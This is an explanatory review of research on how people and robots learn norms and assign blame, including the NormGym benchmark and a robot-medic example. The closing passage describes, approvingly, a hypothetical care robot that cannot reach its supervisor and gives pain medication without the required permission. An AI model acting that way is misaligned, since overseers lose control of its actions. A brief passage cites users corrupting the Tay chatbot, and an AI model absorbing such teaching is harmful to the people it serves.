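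These experiments are better evidence for learning from instruction than from behaviour, because the experimenter named the correct action and marked the other as a mistake, or explained the rules of the game. A later experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, which Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) describe in *Young children's protest*, comes closer to what Malle and colleagues claim. An adult performed an action without naming it, either as if recognising something familiar or as if making it up on the spot. When the adult had seemed to recognise the action, children protested more often against a puppet that did something else. It made no difference whether the adult had seemed to be teaching them.

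Brandl and colleagues doubt that protest always shows an understanding of norms. They suggest that children may instead be

- standing in for an adult whose instructions the puppet ignored
- helping a puppet that seems unable to perform the action
- reacting to the mismatch between what the puppet announced and what it did.

To test these doubts, they used toy figures to act out a story about a traffic light for 37 children aged three to five. When a figure crossed the road at a red light, only five children spoke up, one of them in normative language. When a figure announced that it would cross the road but crossed the yard instead, 15 spoke up, six of them in normative language. The researchers also acted out the daxing game with toy figures, and 15 of 32 children protested in normative terms, about as often as in the original experiment. The story format therefore probably doesn't explain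 why so few children objected to crossing at the red light.

The daxing result therefore seems reproducible, but its meaning is disputed. The mismatch cannot explain all of it. In *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009) had a third party use familiar objects in the ordinary way at one of two places, which was a mistake only at the place where a game had given the objects a special function. Three-year-olds were sensitive to the difference, and Brandl and colleagues' own overview of the research lists this study as free of the mismatch problem. The influence of authority is harder to exclude, because an adult introduced the rules. That matters because the 2019 definition requires a demand from enough of the community, not just one adult.

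In *Developing an understanding of social norms and games*, Brinck (2014) raises a further objection, that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so experiments with them reveal little about how children learn norms. For instance, someone who moves a bishop like a rook is no longer playing chess, but someone who shouts in a library is still using the library. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) defend a broader reading of social norms that includes game rules. They hold that children of two or three already see such rules as binding on everyone, not only on themselves.

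### From what people do to what they should do

Children often treat what is common as what is right. The University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be* describes an experiment in which participants met two invented groups with different habits, the Hibbles and the Glerks. Participants then judged individuals who fit in with their group and individuals who didn't, such as a Hibble who played with Glerk toys. Children between four and 13 disapproved of those who didn't fit in, though less so as they got older, and adults did not share the children's judgments. Heyes notes that children explained their disapproval with phrases such as "that's not allowed", even when the habit was only listening to a certain kind of music.

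Researchers repeated the experiment in mainland China with children of the same ages and with adults. *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* reports the same tendency there, with some differences, so the tendency is unlikely to be peculiar to American children.

It may not be specific to social norms, though. *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development* reports experiments with 747 people, adults and children aged four to nine. Participants said it was wrong for a member of a category to behave atypically, whether the category was a social group or a kind of animal. Animals don't have community norms under the 2019 definition, so the children may have been expressing a general idea of how category members ought to be.

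Tworek and Cimpian propose a different but compatible explanation, based on five studies with 629 children and adults. People tend to explain a regularity by the nature of the things involved. For example, they think people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, and overlook the history of the custom. Roses then seem naturally suited to the occasion, so giving them seems good.

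Heyes thinks adults also confuse what is common with what is right. Across 30 European countries, adults who thought questionable behaviours, such as paying cash to avoid tax, were more common tended to rate them as more justifiable. This correlation could arise because people who see nothing wrong with avoiding tax overestimate how many others do it, but Heyes adds that the evidence is not only correlational.

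In terms of the 2019 definition, these learners observe prevalence and assume normative demand. The assumption is useful when the two go together, as they usually do, but otherwise it leads learners to infer norms that don't exist. For example, a robot that relied on it would see many people eating ice cream at the beach and conclude that people there ought to eat ice cream.

Infants may connect fitting in with being approved of before their first birthday. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured how much 11-month-olds' pupils widened, a sign of surprise. The infants seemed surprised when others disapproved of someone who behaved like everyone else, or approved of someone who behaved differently. They may have expected approval to follow conformity without any notion that people *ought* to conform.

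Older children can distinguish how people behave from how people should behave. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025), children saw a slideshow about an unfamiliar "Neighborhood X" where people behaved either helpfully or antisocially. The children quickly inferred how people there tended to behave, including in ways they had not seen, and adjusted their own behaviour when acting in that neighbourhood, but their views about how people should behave did not change.

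Young children may also give more weight to behaviour than to disapproval. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (2014) compared the influence of a group's actions with that of people's reactions to them, and the actions had the stronger influence. Malle and colleagues regard disapproval as clear evidence of a norm, but a young child who sees one person frown at something everybody does may give the frown little weight.

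### A learner that tracks its uncertainty

In 2017, Sarathy and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns norms from several sources that may disagree. They used Dempster-Shafer theory, a theory of evidence that replaces a single probability with an interval [α, β] between 0 and 1. The lower number, called belief, is how strongly the evidence supports the norm. The upper number, called plausibility, is how far the evidence is compatible with the norm. The gap between them shows how much is still unknown.

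A single probability of 0.5 could mean that visitors are evenly divided about whispering or that nobody has asked them. The intervals distinguish these cases, since the first would be close to [0.5, 0.5] and the second is [0, 1].

Sarathy and colleagues illustrate the notation with invented values for a library. "Yelling is forbidden" has the interval [0.9, 1], so it is almost certainly a norm. "Talking is obligatory" has [0, 0.3] and is probably not one, while "talking is forbidden" has [0.3, 0.6] and remains in doubt. They describe the interval for obligatory talking as tight and the one for forbidden talking as wider, but both are 0.3 wide and differ only in position.

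The algorithm works as follows:

1. It takes a set of possible norms of one type for one context, such as everything that a library might permit. Each starts at [0, 1], which represents complete ignorance.
2. It takes one source of evidence, which could be a student, a librarian or a sign. For each norm, the source's "endorsement" is 1 (true), 0 (false) or unknown. If a student is reading, that counts as endorsing the permission to read.
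3. It works out what the interval would be given that source's endorsements. A clear yes gives [1, 1] and a clear no gives [0, 0].
4. It mixes this result with the old interval. The new α is p₁ times the old α plus p₂ times the source's α, and the same goes for β. Here p₁ is the weight on what the algorithm has already learned and p₂ is the weight on the new evidence.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for every source.

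Each source also carries a weight for its reliability or expertise. A designer could implement this by giving a more reliable source a larger p₂. The table tracks the norm "whispering is permitted in the library", with invented weights of 0.2 for an ordinary visitor and 0.4 for a librarian. In each row, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1.

| Evidence | p₂ | New interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | [0, 1] | 1 |
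| A student whispers | 0.2 | [0.20, 1.00] | 0.80 |
| Another visitor whispers | 0.2 | [0.36, 1.00] | 0.64 |
| A librarian says it isn't allowed | 0.4 | [0.22, 0.60] | 0.38 |
| A third visitor whispers | 0.2 | [0.37, 0.68] | 0.31 |

The librarian's objection multiplies both ends of the interval by 0.6, so 0.36 becomes about 0.22 and 1 becomes 0.6. The interval moves down and gets narrower. After four sources, the learner has a fair amount of evidence but is still undecided, which seems right when visitors whisper and the librarian objects.

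Every clear answer narrows the interval by the same proportion, whether or not it agrees with earlier ones. The interval's width therefore reflects the amount of evidence, and its position reflects what the evidence supports. With fixed weights, later evidence has more influence. If p₂ were always 0.1, the last of 30 answers would have about 20 times the influence of the first. Sarathy and colleagues note that a designer can tune how much the order matters, and also ran the algorithm repeatedly with the answers in random order.

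They tested the algorithm on the answers of 30 people from their recognition experiment, who had said whether various actions were allowed in a library or on a jogging path. The algorithm considered six actions for each place. Four (running, sitting, walking and washing hands) were the same in both, so it had to learn, for example, that people may run on the path but not in the library. All the norms were permissions, and every participant had equal weight. The intervals narrowed around the share of people who had said yes, which the algorithm never received. The runs in random order gave very similar results.

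The demonstration succeeded, but the task was fairly easy. Averaging the answers would have given nearly the same figures, though without the intervals. There was also little risk of mixing up the two places, because the algorithm handled each one's norms as a separate set. The method needs much more computation as the set grows, since it evaluates every possible combination of true and false norms. Six norms have 64 combinations, while the 14 actions in the original experiment would have 16,384.

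The algorithm learned from participants' direct answers about what is allowed, although Sarathy and colleagues present the test as learning from simple observation. A robot in a real library would have to infer what is allowed from people's behaviour, which is the harder part of learning. In their example, a visitor eats in an armchair near a sign that forbids food, and under step 2 this person would count as evidence that eating is permitted. The format can include the sign as a second source with a larger weight, but somebody has to choose that weight.

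### The case against learning from rewards

Malle and colleagues object to two reward-based methods that many machine learning researchers would use to teach robots norms. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, it observes other agents and works out what rewards would explain their behaviour.

Some of their objections are practical. An agent that learns from rewards has to make mistakes, which is unacceptable when a mistake could mean pushing someone in a hospital. The robot could practise in a virtual world, but building one with realistic social reactions may be as hard as building norms into the robot directly. An agent that learns from other agents' punishments avoids some of the danger, but it would learn little from praise, which is rare, and it would learn about a prohibition only after somebody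 had broken it.

They also object that, without additions, inverse reinforcement learning cannot separate actions that benefit the individual from actions that benefit the community, and that it has trouble with norms that apply only to certain roles. For example, an agent watching a classroom where students raise their hands before speaking may infer that the teacher keeps breaking the rule. In 2020, Malle and colleagues added that an ordinary reward function does not distinguish one person's preference from a norm of the whole community.

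Their main objection, a familiar one, is that such an agent does not store norms as norms, so it cannot state them or detect when they conflict. This fairly describes basic reinforcement learning, but there are at least three replies.

Malle and colleagues acknowledge that Daniel Kasenberg and Scheutz, one of their own group, had developed algorithms that learn explicit norms from observed behaviour and can recognise when norms conflict. They therefore object to the form in which an agent stores what it learns, not to learning from behaviour as such.

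Other researchers have changed the methods themselves. *NormGym* describes two such lines of research. In inverse *constrained* reinforcement learning, the agent watches people who obey some hidden constraint and infers what the constraint is. This could recover some prohibitions that nobody breaks, as with the visitors who walk around the lawn. In Bayesian rule induction, the agent updates the probabilities of possible rules as it sees others keep or break them. Both methods produce a rule that is separate from anyone's goals. But a constraint inferred from behaviour alone could be a physical inconvenience, so the agent would need more evidence to know that people demand it of each other.

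The third reply is that language models can still describe the norm in words after training with rewards. This removes the objection that such agents cannot express what they have learned. Researchers can test whether the description is correct, as *NormGym* does.

### A starting set of norms and a teaching game

Malle and colleagues recommended a hybrid approach, where designers give a robot an initial set of norms and the robot learns more from the people around it. Observation alone would give the robot too few examples to learn context-specific norms. The robot also could not reliably estimate how many people obey a norm, so a designer would supply a starting value, and the robot would revise it by watching people and asking them.

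They developed this into a method in 2020, with a nurse's assistant robot as the main example. Researchers first ask members of the hospital's community to find out which norms apply there, using the same kinds of tasks as in their experiments with pictures. They add material from nursing courses and hospital manuals, and interview the people who will deal with the robot. The result is the "starting norm base", which they don't expect to be complete.

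The robot, at this stage only a computer program, then plays a "norm-learning game" with human teachers from the same community. A teacher might tell it that it is at the front desk and that the supervising nurse wants it to take medication to Ms. Jones's room. The robot proposes a series of actions and the teacher corrects them. Malle and colleagues expect three kinds of mistake:

- The robot misjudges the context. The teacher tells it where it is and may point out features that would help it recognise the place next time.
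- It is missing a norm. The teacher might add that it needs the chief physician's permission before it picks up pain medication.
- It has the wrong strength for a norm. If it plans to walk through a patient's open door without announcing itself, the teacher can tell it that announcing itself is more important. The robot keeps both actions and adjusts their values.

The game addresses the main weakness of observation because a robot can propose something forbidden and hear why it is wrong without harming anyone. Participants in experiments by Malle and colleagues listed more prescriptions than prohibitions, so the researchers expect people to teach prescriptions more readily. This may make the game especially useful. The robot could also compare the teachers' feedback and ask about inconsistencies, which might prompt the community to discuss its own norms.

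In the simple first version, the teacher would state the context in words, choose from a limited list of actions and give only certain types of feedback. Later versions would use virtual reality, and the physical robot would enter the hospital only once it had proved reliable. Malle and colleagues described the plan in detail but wrote that a full test was "yet to come", so the 2020 paper does not show how well people can teach a robot this way.

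The norms a robot learns would depend heavily on its teachers. In 2019, Malle and colleagues cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages, as a case of people deliberately corrupting an artificial agent. They answered that children also have some bad teachers and that communities usually make up for them. This is less reassuring for robots than for children, because a company could copy one badly taught norm base to thousands of machines. Choosing the teachers and comparing their answers, as the game does, is a better safeguard than trusting whoever is nearby.

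### Learning a hidden norm from other agents

*NormGym*, published in November 2026, tests the part of learning that the starting norm base is meant to make easier. Each of its communities occupies a grid that represents a familiar place, such as a café, where six to ten agents go about their own tasks. Nobody tells the newcomer the local norm. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, and include leaving by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns, and queuing in a zigzag.

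The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café while pursuing its own goals. At least one of the other agents breaks the norm, and any agent that breaks it gets a red X for one step. The newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is and can revise this after every step. The researchers then allow no more revisions and test the newcomer in the café and in a new place, in situations where the shortest route would break the norm. "Joint success" means that the newcomer completes its whole task without breaking the norm.

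| Agent | Joint success in the café | Joint success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0% | 0% |
| People (best result for each norm) | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The human figure is based only on the best performance on each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, so about four people tried each one. The researchers wanted to show that people could solve the tasks, not to measure how well people usually do. The typical person would probably score lower, so the results don't show how far the best model is behind people in general.

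The models' stated beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they saw agents behave correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 unpunished moves that broke this supposed rule, but dropped the rule only when one of its own moves brought a penalty. Most human participants reported relying either on watching others or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

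Part of this difference may come from how the models received the evidence. A model's own punishments were reported in the written prompt, while the marks on other agents appeared in the picture. The models also had a detailed memory of only the last ten steps, plus a few earlier violations, which makes it hard to notice that 173 moves have gone unpunished. A model with a longer memory and a written list of everyone's penalties might learn more from others.

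In this setting, GPT-5.6 Sol could tell a common practice from a demand, a distinction that Malle and colleagues feared learning agents would miss. The researchers took eight norms that the model had handled perfectly and gave all the other agents an additional habit unrelated to the norm. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm.

Ordinary reinforcement learning did much worse. The researchers trained a separate network on each norm for a million steps in the café. The better of two designs reached 12.7% joint success there and 2.0% in new places. This fits the argument that such agents learn behaviour and not norms, but it is not a clean test. The networks had seen only the café, so they may have failed elsewhere because the layout was unfamiliar. They also completed few tasks even in the café, although one design completed all of them without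 penalties for violations or collisions.

Further training helped only a little. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some of the norms and tested it on other norms from the same family. Training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions worked best, raising joint success from 0% to 13.7%. The model still hardly revised its beliefs after watching other agents. Larger models might benefit more.

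In *NormGym*, norms divide behaviour into permissible and impermissible and are "backed by observable sanctions", whereas Malle and colleagues' 2019 definition does not include sanctions. Punishment in the test is immediate, public and unmistakable, so disapproval is much better evidence of a norm than it is in ordinary life, where a library visitor who talks too loudly may get only a glance.

In other ways the test is harder than learning norms in ordinary life. The norms are arbitrary, so the newcomer cannot infer them from who benefits, and it cannot ask anyone about them. A robot in Malle's hospital would start with most of the norms it needed and could ask a nurse about the rest.

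## Reasoning about norms and acting on them

People use the norms they have learned both to judge what has happened and to decide what to do. Malle's group has a detailed theory of judgment, which centres on blame and draws on many experiments, but only a sketch of how norms guide action. Its account of action relies on two older studies of how surroundings affect behaviour, and neither supports that account as well as the group suggests.

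### Judging events and judging people

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) distinguishes three kinds of judgment: setting or affirming a norm, judging an event, and judging a person. A librarian who announces that phones must be off is setting or affirming a norm. If a phone rings in the library, a reader who thinks "that shouldn't happen in here" is judging the event, while one who thinks the owner deserves blame for leaving the sound on is judging the person.

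An event judgment only requires knowing a norm and noticing that something broke it. Blame also requires facts about a person, such as what they intended, and other people expect the blamer to know those facts. Malle and colleagues point out that people can call an act wrong without being able to explain why, but that it would be unacceptable to blame someone without being able to explain why they deserve it. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* describes communities as setting standards of evidence for blame because blaming has drawbacks for everyone involved. Blame also differs from anger, since people get angry at the weather, and participants in experiments blame fictional characters without getting angry at them.

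Malle (2020), in *Moral Judgments*, later separated simple evaluations ("that's bad") from judgments that an intentional action was morally wrong. He suggests that judgments may form a hierarchy from simple to complex, but his estimates of their speed don't show that blame is the last stage of a sequence. The estimates increase with complexity, from 300 to 600 milliseconds for evaluation to about 800 for a judgment of wrongness and about 1,600 for blame, but the figure for evaluation comes from electrical activity in the brain. When people have to report how bad something is, they take about 1,600 milliseconds, as long as they take to assign blame.

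Better evidence that these judgments differ comes from Cushman (2008), which found that people judge whether an act is wrong mainly by the agent's beliefs and desires, while blame and punishment also depend on whether the agent caused harm. Other studies found almost no difference between ratings of "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy". Malle suspects that the method used in these studies hid the difference, because they covered only completed actions and used rating scales for judgments that people usually express as a yes or no.

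### The path to blame

In the "path model", Malle and colleagues describe the questions an observer asks on the way to blaming someone. For the ringing phone, they would be:

1. Did something violate a norm? The phone rang in a quiet reading room.
2. Did a person cause it? If a faulty smoke alarm had made the noise, readers might be annoyed, but they would have nobody to blame.
3. Did the person do it intentionally?
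4. If so, what were their reasons? An owner who left the sound on because a hospital might call deserves less blame than one who couldn't be bothered to turn it off.
5. If not, should they have prevented it, and could they have? An owner who forgot about the phone could have checked it. One whose phone switched its own sound back on probably couldn't have known.

The fork after the third question is the most original part of the theory. Many psychologists had found that people blame intentional violations more than accidents. Malle and colleagues add that whether a violation was intentional also changes what the observer looks for next. They think that after an accident, people usually consider whether someone had a duty to prevent it before considering whether they could have, because the duty takes less information to establish. Everyone knows that drivers must avoid hitting pedestrians,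 but finding out whether a particular driver could have braked in time takes investigation.

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) called an earlier version a "step model". The 2014 version makes it clearer that people do not always go through the steps one at a time. Someone who hears about a school shooting knows at once that a person did it, that it was intentional and that no reason could justify it.

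### Evidence for the order

Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, distinguishes the information people use in moral judgment from the process that turns it into a verdict. The evidence about which information people use is strong. Children understand by about age five that intentional harm is worse than accidental harm, and legal systems in the United States, Europe, China and Islamic cultures grade crimes by intention. It is harder to determine whether people consider the information in the order that the path model proposes.

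Guglielmo and Malle ran the most direct test in *Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame* (2017). They told participants about negative events and recorded what the participants wanted to know. One study limited how participants could seek information, another let them ask freely, and a third put them under time pressure. In all three, participants were most likely to ask about causes first, then intention, and then either reasons or preventability. They were also fastest when they asked in that order.

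This is good evidence of how people investigate when they know little. But part of the result follows from the meaning of the questions, since it makes no sense to ask why someone did something before establishing that anyone did it. Also, people who watch an event in person often learn about the cause, intention and harm all at once, and the studies do not show which they consider first in that case.

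Andrew Monroe and Malle also found in experiments that people can revise their blame within about 2.5 seconds of learning something new. Their first judgment does not seem to limit the revision, although first estimates do in many other tasks.

The psychologist Mark Alicke argues that people often do the reverse, reacting first to the event or the person's character and then interpreting the facts to fit. In one of his experiments, a speeding driver caused an accident. Participants attributed worse states of mind, such as recklessness, to the driver when he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than when he was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present. Malle replies that information about character also gives people reasonable grounds for inferring what someone was thinking. To settle the matter, researchers would have to measure people's first reactions separately from blame and then track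 the inferences that follow.

Two published replies to the 2014 theory raise related doubts. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that people may go back and forth between blame and judgments about causes. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, point to a possible exception to the path model: some people blame rape victims, who have not committed the violation. Malle and colleagues can partly explain this, because people who focus on what a victim could have done differently are more likely to think that the victim could have prevented the attack. But that explanation concerns the last question on the path, which people should never reach when judging a victim.

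People also apply the steps unevenly. In another of Monroe and Malle's studies, strong supporters of an American political party reduced their blame less when they learned that a member of the other side had acted by accident or for a good reason. Overall, the evidence for the order in which people seek information is stronger than the evidence that their verdict never affects how they read the facts.

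### When intentions count for less

The path model gives intention a central place, but how much intention matters varies a good deal with age and attention. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, report that three-year-olds often blame accidental and intentional harm equally, and that children base punishment on outcomes until they are about seven. From around 60, people again become harsher about accidents. Adults do the same when a second task occupies their attention, although they can still tell that the harm was accidental. This fits Guglielmo and Malle's result under time pressure. People who are distracted or rushed seem to recognize intention as usual but give it less weight.

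The law also sometimes disregards intention. English courts can hold a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one, and someone who breaks a contract is generally liable whether or not they meant to. Lawmakers tend to adopt such rules when state of mind is hard to prove or an activity is very dangerous.

The largest differences are between societies. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) review a search of historical ethnographies that found relevant information on 38 societies. In 16 of them, at least one norm, usually about killing, required the same punishment or compensation whether or not the person had intended the harm. Barrett had also led an experiment in ten societies. In one of its stories, a man puts insecticide in the local water supply, either knowing it is poisonous or believing it is safe. People in Los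 Angeles excused honest mistakes almost completely, but people in most of the other societies did not, and some considered the mistaken poisoner nearly or exactly as bad as the deliberate one.

Barrett and Saxe nevertheless reject the idea that some cultures ignore what people think and intend. Every society in the experiment accepted some reasons for hitting a man, including self-defence. In Madagascar, many people believe that incest brings disaster on the community whether or not the couple knew they were related, but the same people treat killing a neighbour's chicken by accident quite differently from killing it on purpose. Rules about compensation may have little to do with blame, because a family that has lost someone needs support however the death happened.

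One of Barrett and Saxe's statistical arguments is weaker. In the experiment, the effect of intention varied about as much between societies as between stories, so it is fairer to conclude that culture and context matter about equally. They add that societies differed about twice as much in how they judged the stories, but that comparison is not about intention.

The path model still describes which questions people ask when they assign blame. But it cannot specify in advance how much an honest mistake should reduce blame, so a norm-competent robot would have to learn that for each community, and probably for each kind of norm.

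### Ordinary reasoning and the role of emotion

After noticing a violation, an observer deciding whether to blame someone looks for causes, intentions and reasons. People use the same abilities outside morality, such as when they wonder why a friend has moved to another city. Voiklis and Malle conclude that mature moral capacities rely heavily on this "social cognition", the ability to make sense of other people's behaviour. If they are right, moral reasoning is ordinary causal and social reasoning applied to norms, and an engineer would not have to build a separate moral faculty.

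Research on autism offers some support for the idea that judging people depends on ordinary social reasoning and judging events mostly does not. Autistic people, who often have difficulty inferring what others think, can reliably detect norm violations and tell different kinds apart. But they are more likely than other people to consider accidental harm as punishable as intentional harm. This difference shrinks when experimenters make the person's intention very obvious.

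Joshua Knobe, the philosopher who later advised the Navy project, found that participants in his experiments said someone had intentionally caused a side effect that harmed the environment, but not one that helped it. If moral views affect what people count as intentional, then norms cannot simply be added to a morally neutral capacity for social reasoning. Malle and colleagues hold that people use the same five criteria to judge whether an act is intentional in moral and nonmoral cases, namely desire, belief, intention, skill and awareness.

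Malle and Scheutz draw on the same view of moral reasoning when they conclude that a robot could make moral judgments without emotion. The best evidence comes from people whose emotions are impaired. Most studies find that psychopaths, who do not respond emotionally to other people's distress, can recognise violations and distinguish moral ones from breaches of convention. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, can do this too, although they often have blunted emotions and little empathy. Malle adds that healthy people seem to judge that something is bad faster than they can report a feeling about it.

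This evidence mostly concerns event judgments, which are the simplest kind, and the findings differ for harder cases. In a 2007 study cited by Malle and colleagues, Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that patients with this brain damage were unusually willing to endorse directly harming one person to save several others. Emotion may therefore matter little for recognising a violation but much more for choosing between two.

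The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gives emotion and intuition a much larger role. He argues that people usually sense at once that something is wrong and look for reasons afterwards, which would explain why they sometimes cannot give any. Malle and colleagues reply that his evidence concerns whether acts are wrong, not how much blame people deserve. In another team's study, participants who were asked to think aloud about which of two people was more to blame had no trouble explaining their answers.

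Luck also affects how much people blame someone, which some researchers take as a sign of emotion. Nobes (2023) describes a story in which participants blamed a character called Garmess more when the other man, Drake, turned out to be an innocent family friend, although everything else was the same. A bad outcome may upset people and make them harsher, but it may also make them think the person was careless, which is a judgment about preventability and fits the path model. Kupfer and colleagues report evidence for both explanations and note that the direct effect of the outcome is clearest for punishment.

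Malle left emotion out of his 2020 review, calling its role controversial and too large a subject to cover there. An unemotional robot could reach the same verdict as a person by a different process, so the case for one does not depend on settling that controversy. But people may also need emotion to act on the norms they know, since psychopaths know the norms but do not care about them. A designer could get a robot to act on norms by making them its goals.

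### What surroundings do to behaviour

Deciding what to do is a different task from judging what someone else did, so the theory of blame cannot also serve as a theory of action. Malle notes that people give different answers when researchers ask "Would you do this?" instead of "Is this permissible?"

Malle and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that norms guide behaviour automatically. They say the first, the littering experiments by Cialdini and colleagues, showed that garbage on the floor triggers the norm against littering. The main result was nearly the opposite, since visitors to the parking garage littered more when the floor was already dirty. The evidence that a little litter makes people litter less was statistically weak.

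Another experiment in the same paper supports the claim better. The researchers varied the message on the handbills. People littered least when the message was a request not to litter, and more as its subject became less related to littering. Evidently, reminding people of a norm can change their behaviour, although here the reminder came from a written message rather than the surroundings.

The other study is *The Silence of the Library*, which Henk Aarts and Ap Dijksterhuis published in 2003. They showed students a picture of either a library or a railway station, and told some of them that they would visit the place afterwards. Students who expected to visit the library were quicker to recognise words related to silence and, in a further experiment, read words aloud more quietly. The picture had neither effect on students who did not expect to visit. Malle and colleagues write that the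 *sight* of a library triggers the norm, but they leave out that a person apparently has to be planning to go there.

The result about recognising words is fairly plausible, since Malle's group also found that people quickly recognise what a scene prescribes. The result about quieter voices is harder to trust, because it is an example of behavioural priming, in which something a person has just seen or read changes their behaviour without their noticing. Several famous findings of this kind have failed to replicate. In 2012, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues tried to repeat an experiment in which words about old age had made people walk more slowly. They found the effect only when the experimenters expected it. In 2018, twenty-three laboratories repeated a study by Dijksterhuis and a colleague in which thinking about professors had improved people's scores on general knowledge questions, and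 found no overall effect.

Evan Weingarten and colleagues did find a modest average effect of priming words on behaviour when they combined 133 studies in 2016, though selective publication may have inflated it. None of this work repeats the library experiment, whose result could still be right. But that experiment is weak support for a general claim that places automatically make people follow norms.

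The robot has to retrieve the library's norms when it enters and then use them, whether or not people do the same without noticing. It therefore matters little to the robot's designer if the claim about people is wrong.

### How norms enter a plan

Malle and colleagues give each type of norm a different function in planning. A prescription creates a goal, and the norm's strength sets the goal's priority. A permission confirms a goal that the agent already has. A prohibition makes the agent stop pursuing a goal if doing so involves a forbidden action or consequence. A hospital robot might have a prescription to take medicine to a patient, permission to use the staff lift, and a prohibition on entering the room during an examination.

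Ideally, the robot would compare every plan it considers with every prohibition it has stored. Malle and colleagues warn that this could require an enormous amount of computing. If a robot can choose between 10 actions at each moment and plans 10 steps ahead, it has 10 billion possible plans. With 1,000 prohibitions, it would need 10 trillion comparisons. Looking up one action in a list, as Scheutz's DIARC does before each step, takes much less computing. But prohibitions also cover consequences, which depend on the whole sequence of actions. The list would also never be complete, because there are countless ways to hurt someone.

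They therefore suggest limiting the robot's contexts and letting it plan mainly from prescriptions, which they consider safe to pursue if the robot has activated the right ones. That view is too optimistic, because a robot can do the right thing in a harmful way, such as by pushing past a patient on crutches to deliver medicine quickly. The robot would still need to check its chosen plan for prohibited actions and consequences, but that is far less work than checking all 10 billion.

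When norms conflict, Malle and colleagues want the robot to choose the plan with the lowest penalty for violations. They give the example of a 2018 algorithm by Kasenberg and Scheutz, in which the penalty is larger if the norm is stronger or the violation lasts longer. In their paper on teaching norms to robots, Malle and colleagues propose treating efficiency as a norm too, perhaps a mild prescription with a strength of 0.3, so that the robot can weigh saving time against being polite. The robot would get no reward for complying with norms, because otherwise it could collect endless rewards for all the prohibitions it was not breaking.

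### The robot medic

When Rensselaer announced the Navy project, it used the example of a robot medic to illustrate the problem. The robot's general duty is to help wounded American soldiers, and it has orders to carry urgently needed medicine to a field hospital. On the way, it meets a marine with a fractured femur. If it stops, it will find that the marine could die of internal bleeding unless it pulls the leg straight (traction), which will be extremely painful.

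The announcement does not give an answer. To see how minimising violation cost would produce one, suppose that three norms apply, with these **invented** strengths on the scale from −1 to +1:

- Deliver urgent medicine without delay: +0.60
- Treat a wounded soldier: +0.75
- Do not cause severe pain: −0.20

The penalty for violating a norm is the absolute value of its strength, and the robot adds up the penalties for each plan. For simplicity, the table leaves out how long a violation lasts.

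| Plan | Norms violated | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | treat the wounded (0.75) | 0.75 |
| Stop and apply traction | deliver without delay (0.60), cause no severe pain (0.20) | 0.80 |
| Stop but do not apply traction | deliver without delay (0.60), treat the wounded (0.75) | 1.35 |

The robot keeps going and leaves the marine behind. If the norm to treat the wounded has a strength of 0.85 instead of 0.75, the penalty for leaving rises to 0.85 and the robot stops to apply traction. That change is smaller than the 0.16 gap between "called for" and "expected" in Malle's ranking of words, when the ratings run from 0 to 1. A commander could therefore reverse the decision by describing the duty with one word instead of the other. Adding the numbers also assumes that the distances between them reflect real differences in strength, which nobody has shown.

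The answer also depends on how far ahead the robot looks. Suppose it uses the original strengths but does not consider traction until it has examined the marine. Stopping carries a penalty of 0.60 and keeping going a penalty of 0.75, so it stops. It then learns about the bleeding. The delay has already happened, so it compares 0.20 for causing pain with 0.75 for leaving the marine untreated, and applies traction. The robot chose the option with the lower penalty each time, but its two choices add up to 0.80, which is more than the 0.75 for keeping going.

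How the designer writes the norms can matter as much as their numerical strengths. Malle gives the example of a father who does nothing wrong when he hurts his daughter while pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection. If necessary medical treatment is likewise an exception to the norm against causing pain, the 0.20 is removed from the table. The total for stopping to apply traction then falls to 0.60, and the robot stops even with the original strengths.

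The table also leaves out how many patients are waiting for the medicine and how likely the marine is to die. A designer could include such facts by giving the norms different strengths in different contexts, but would have to anticipate which facts matter. Malle and colleagues also suggest a threshold for when the robot must consult a supervisor before violating one norm to follow another. That would suit this case if the robot could contact a supervisor from the battlefield.

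### Whether people weigh norms this way

Malle and colleagues write that people "somehow" find a common scale for comparing goals and norms, but do not explain how. People accept that a strong norm can override a weaker one, as when someone lies to save a life. They could reach that judgment by adding up the downsides of each option, but also by simply ranking the norms or looking for exceptions.

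In 2014, Scheutz and Malle had described something closer to a search for exceptions. They wrote that people who cannot meet all their obligations look for reasons why dropping some of them is acceptable. Their care robot, which cannot reach its supervisor for permission to give pain medication, could apply the principle, associated with Kant, that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. Since it cannot get permission, it drops the obligation to get it, along with the ban on giving the medication without permission. It records this reasoning so that it can justify itself to the supervisor later.

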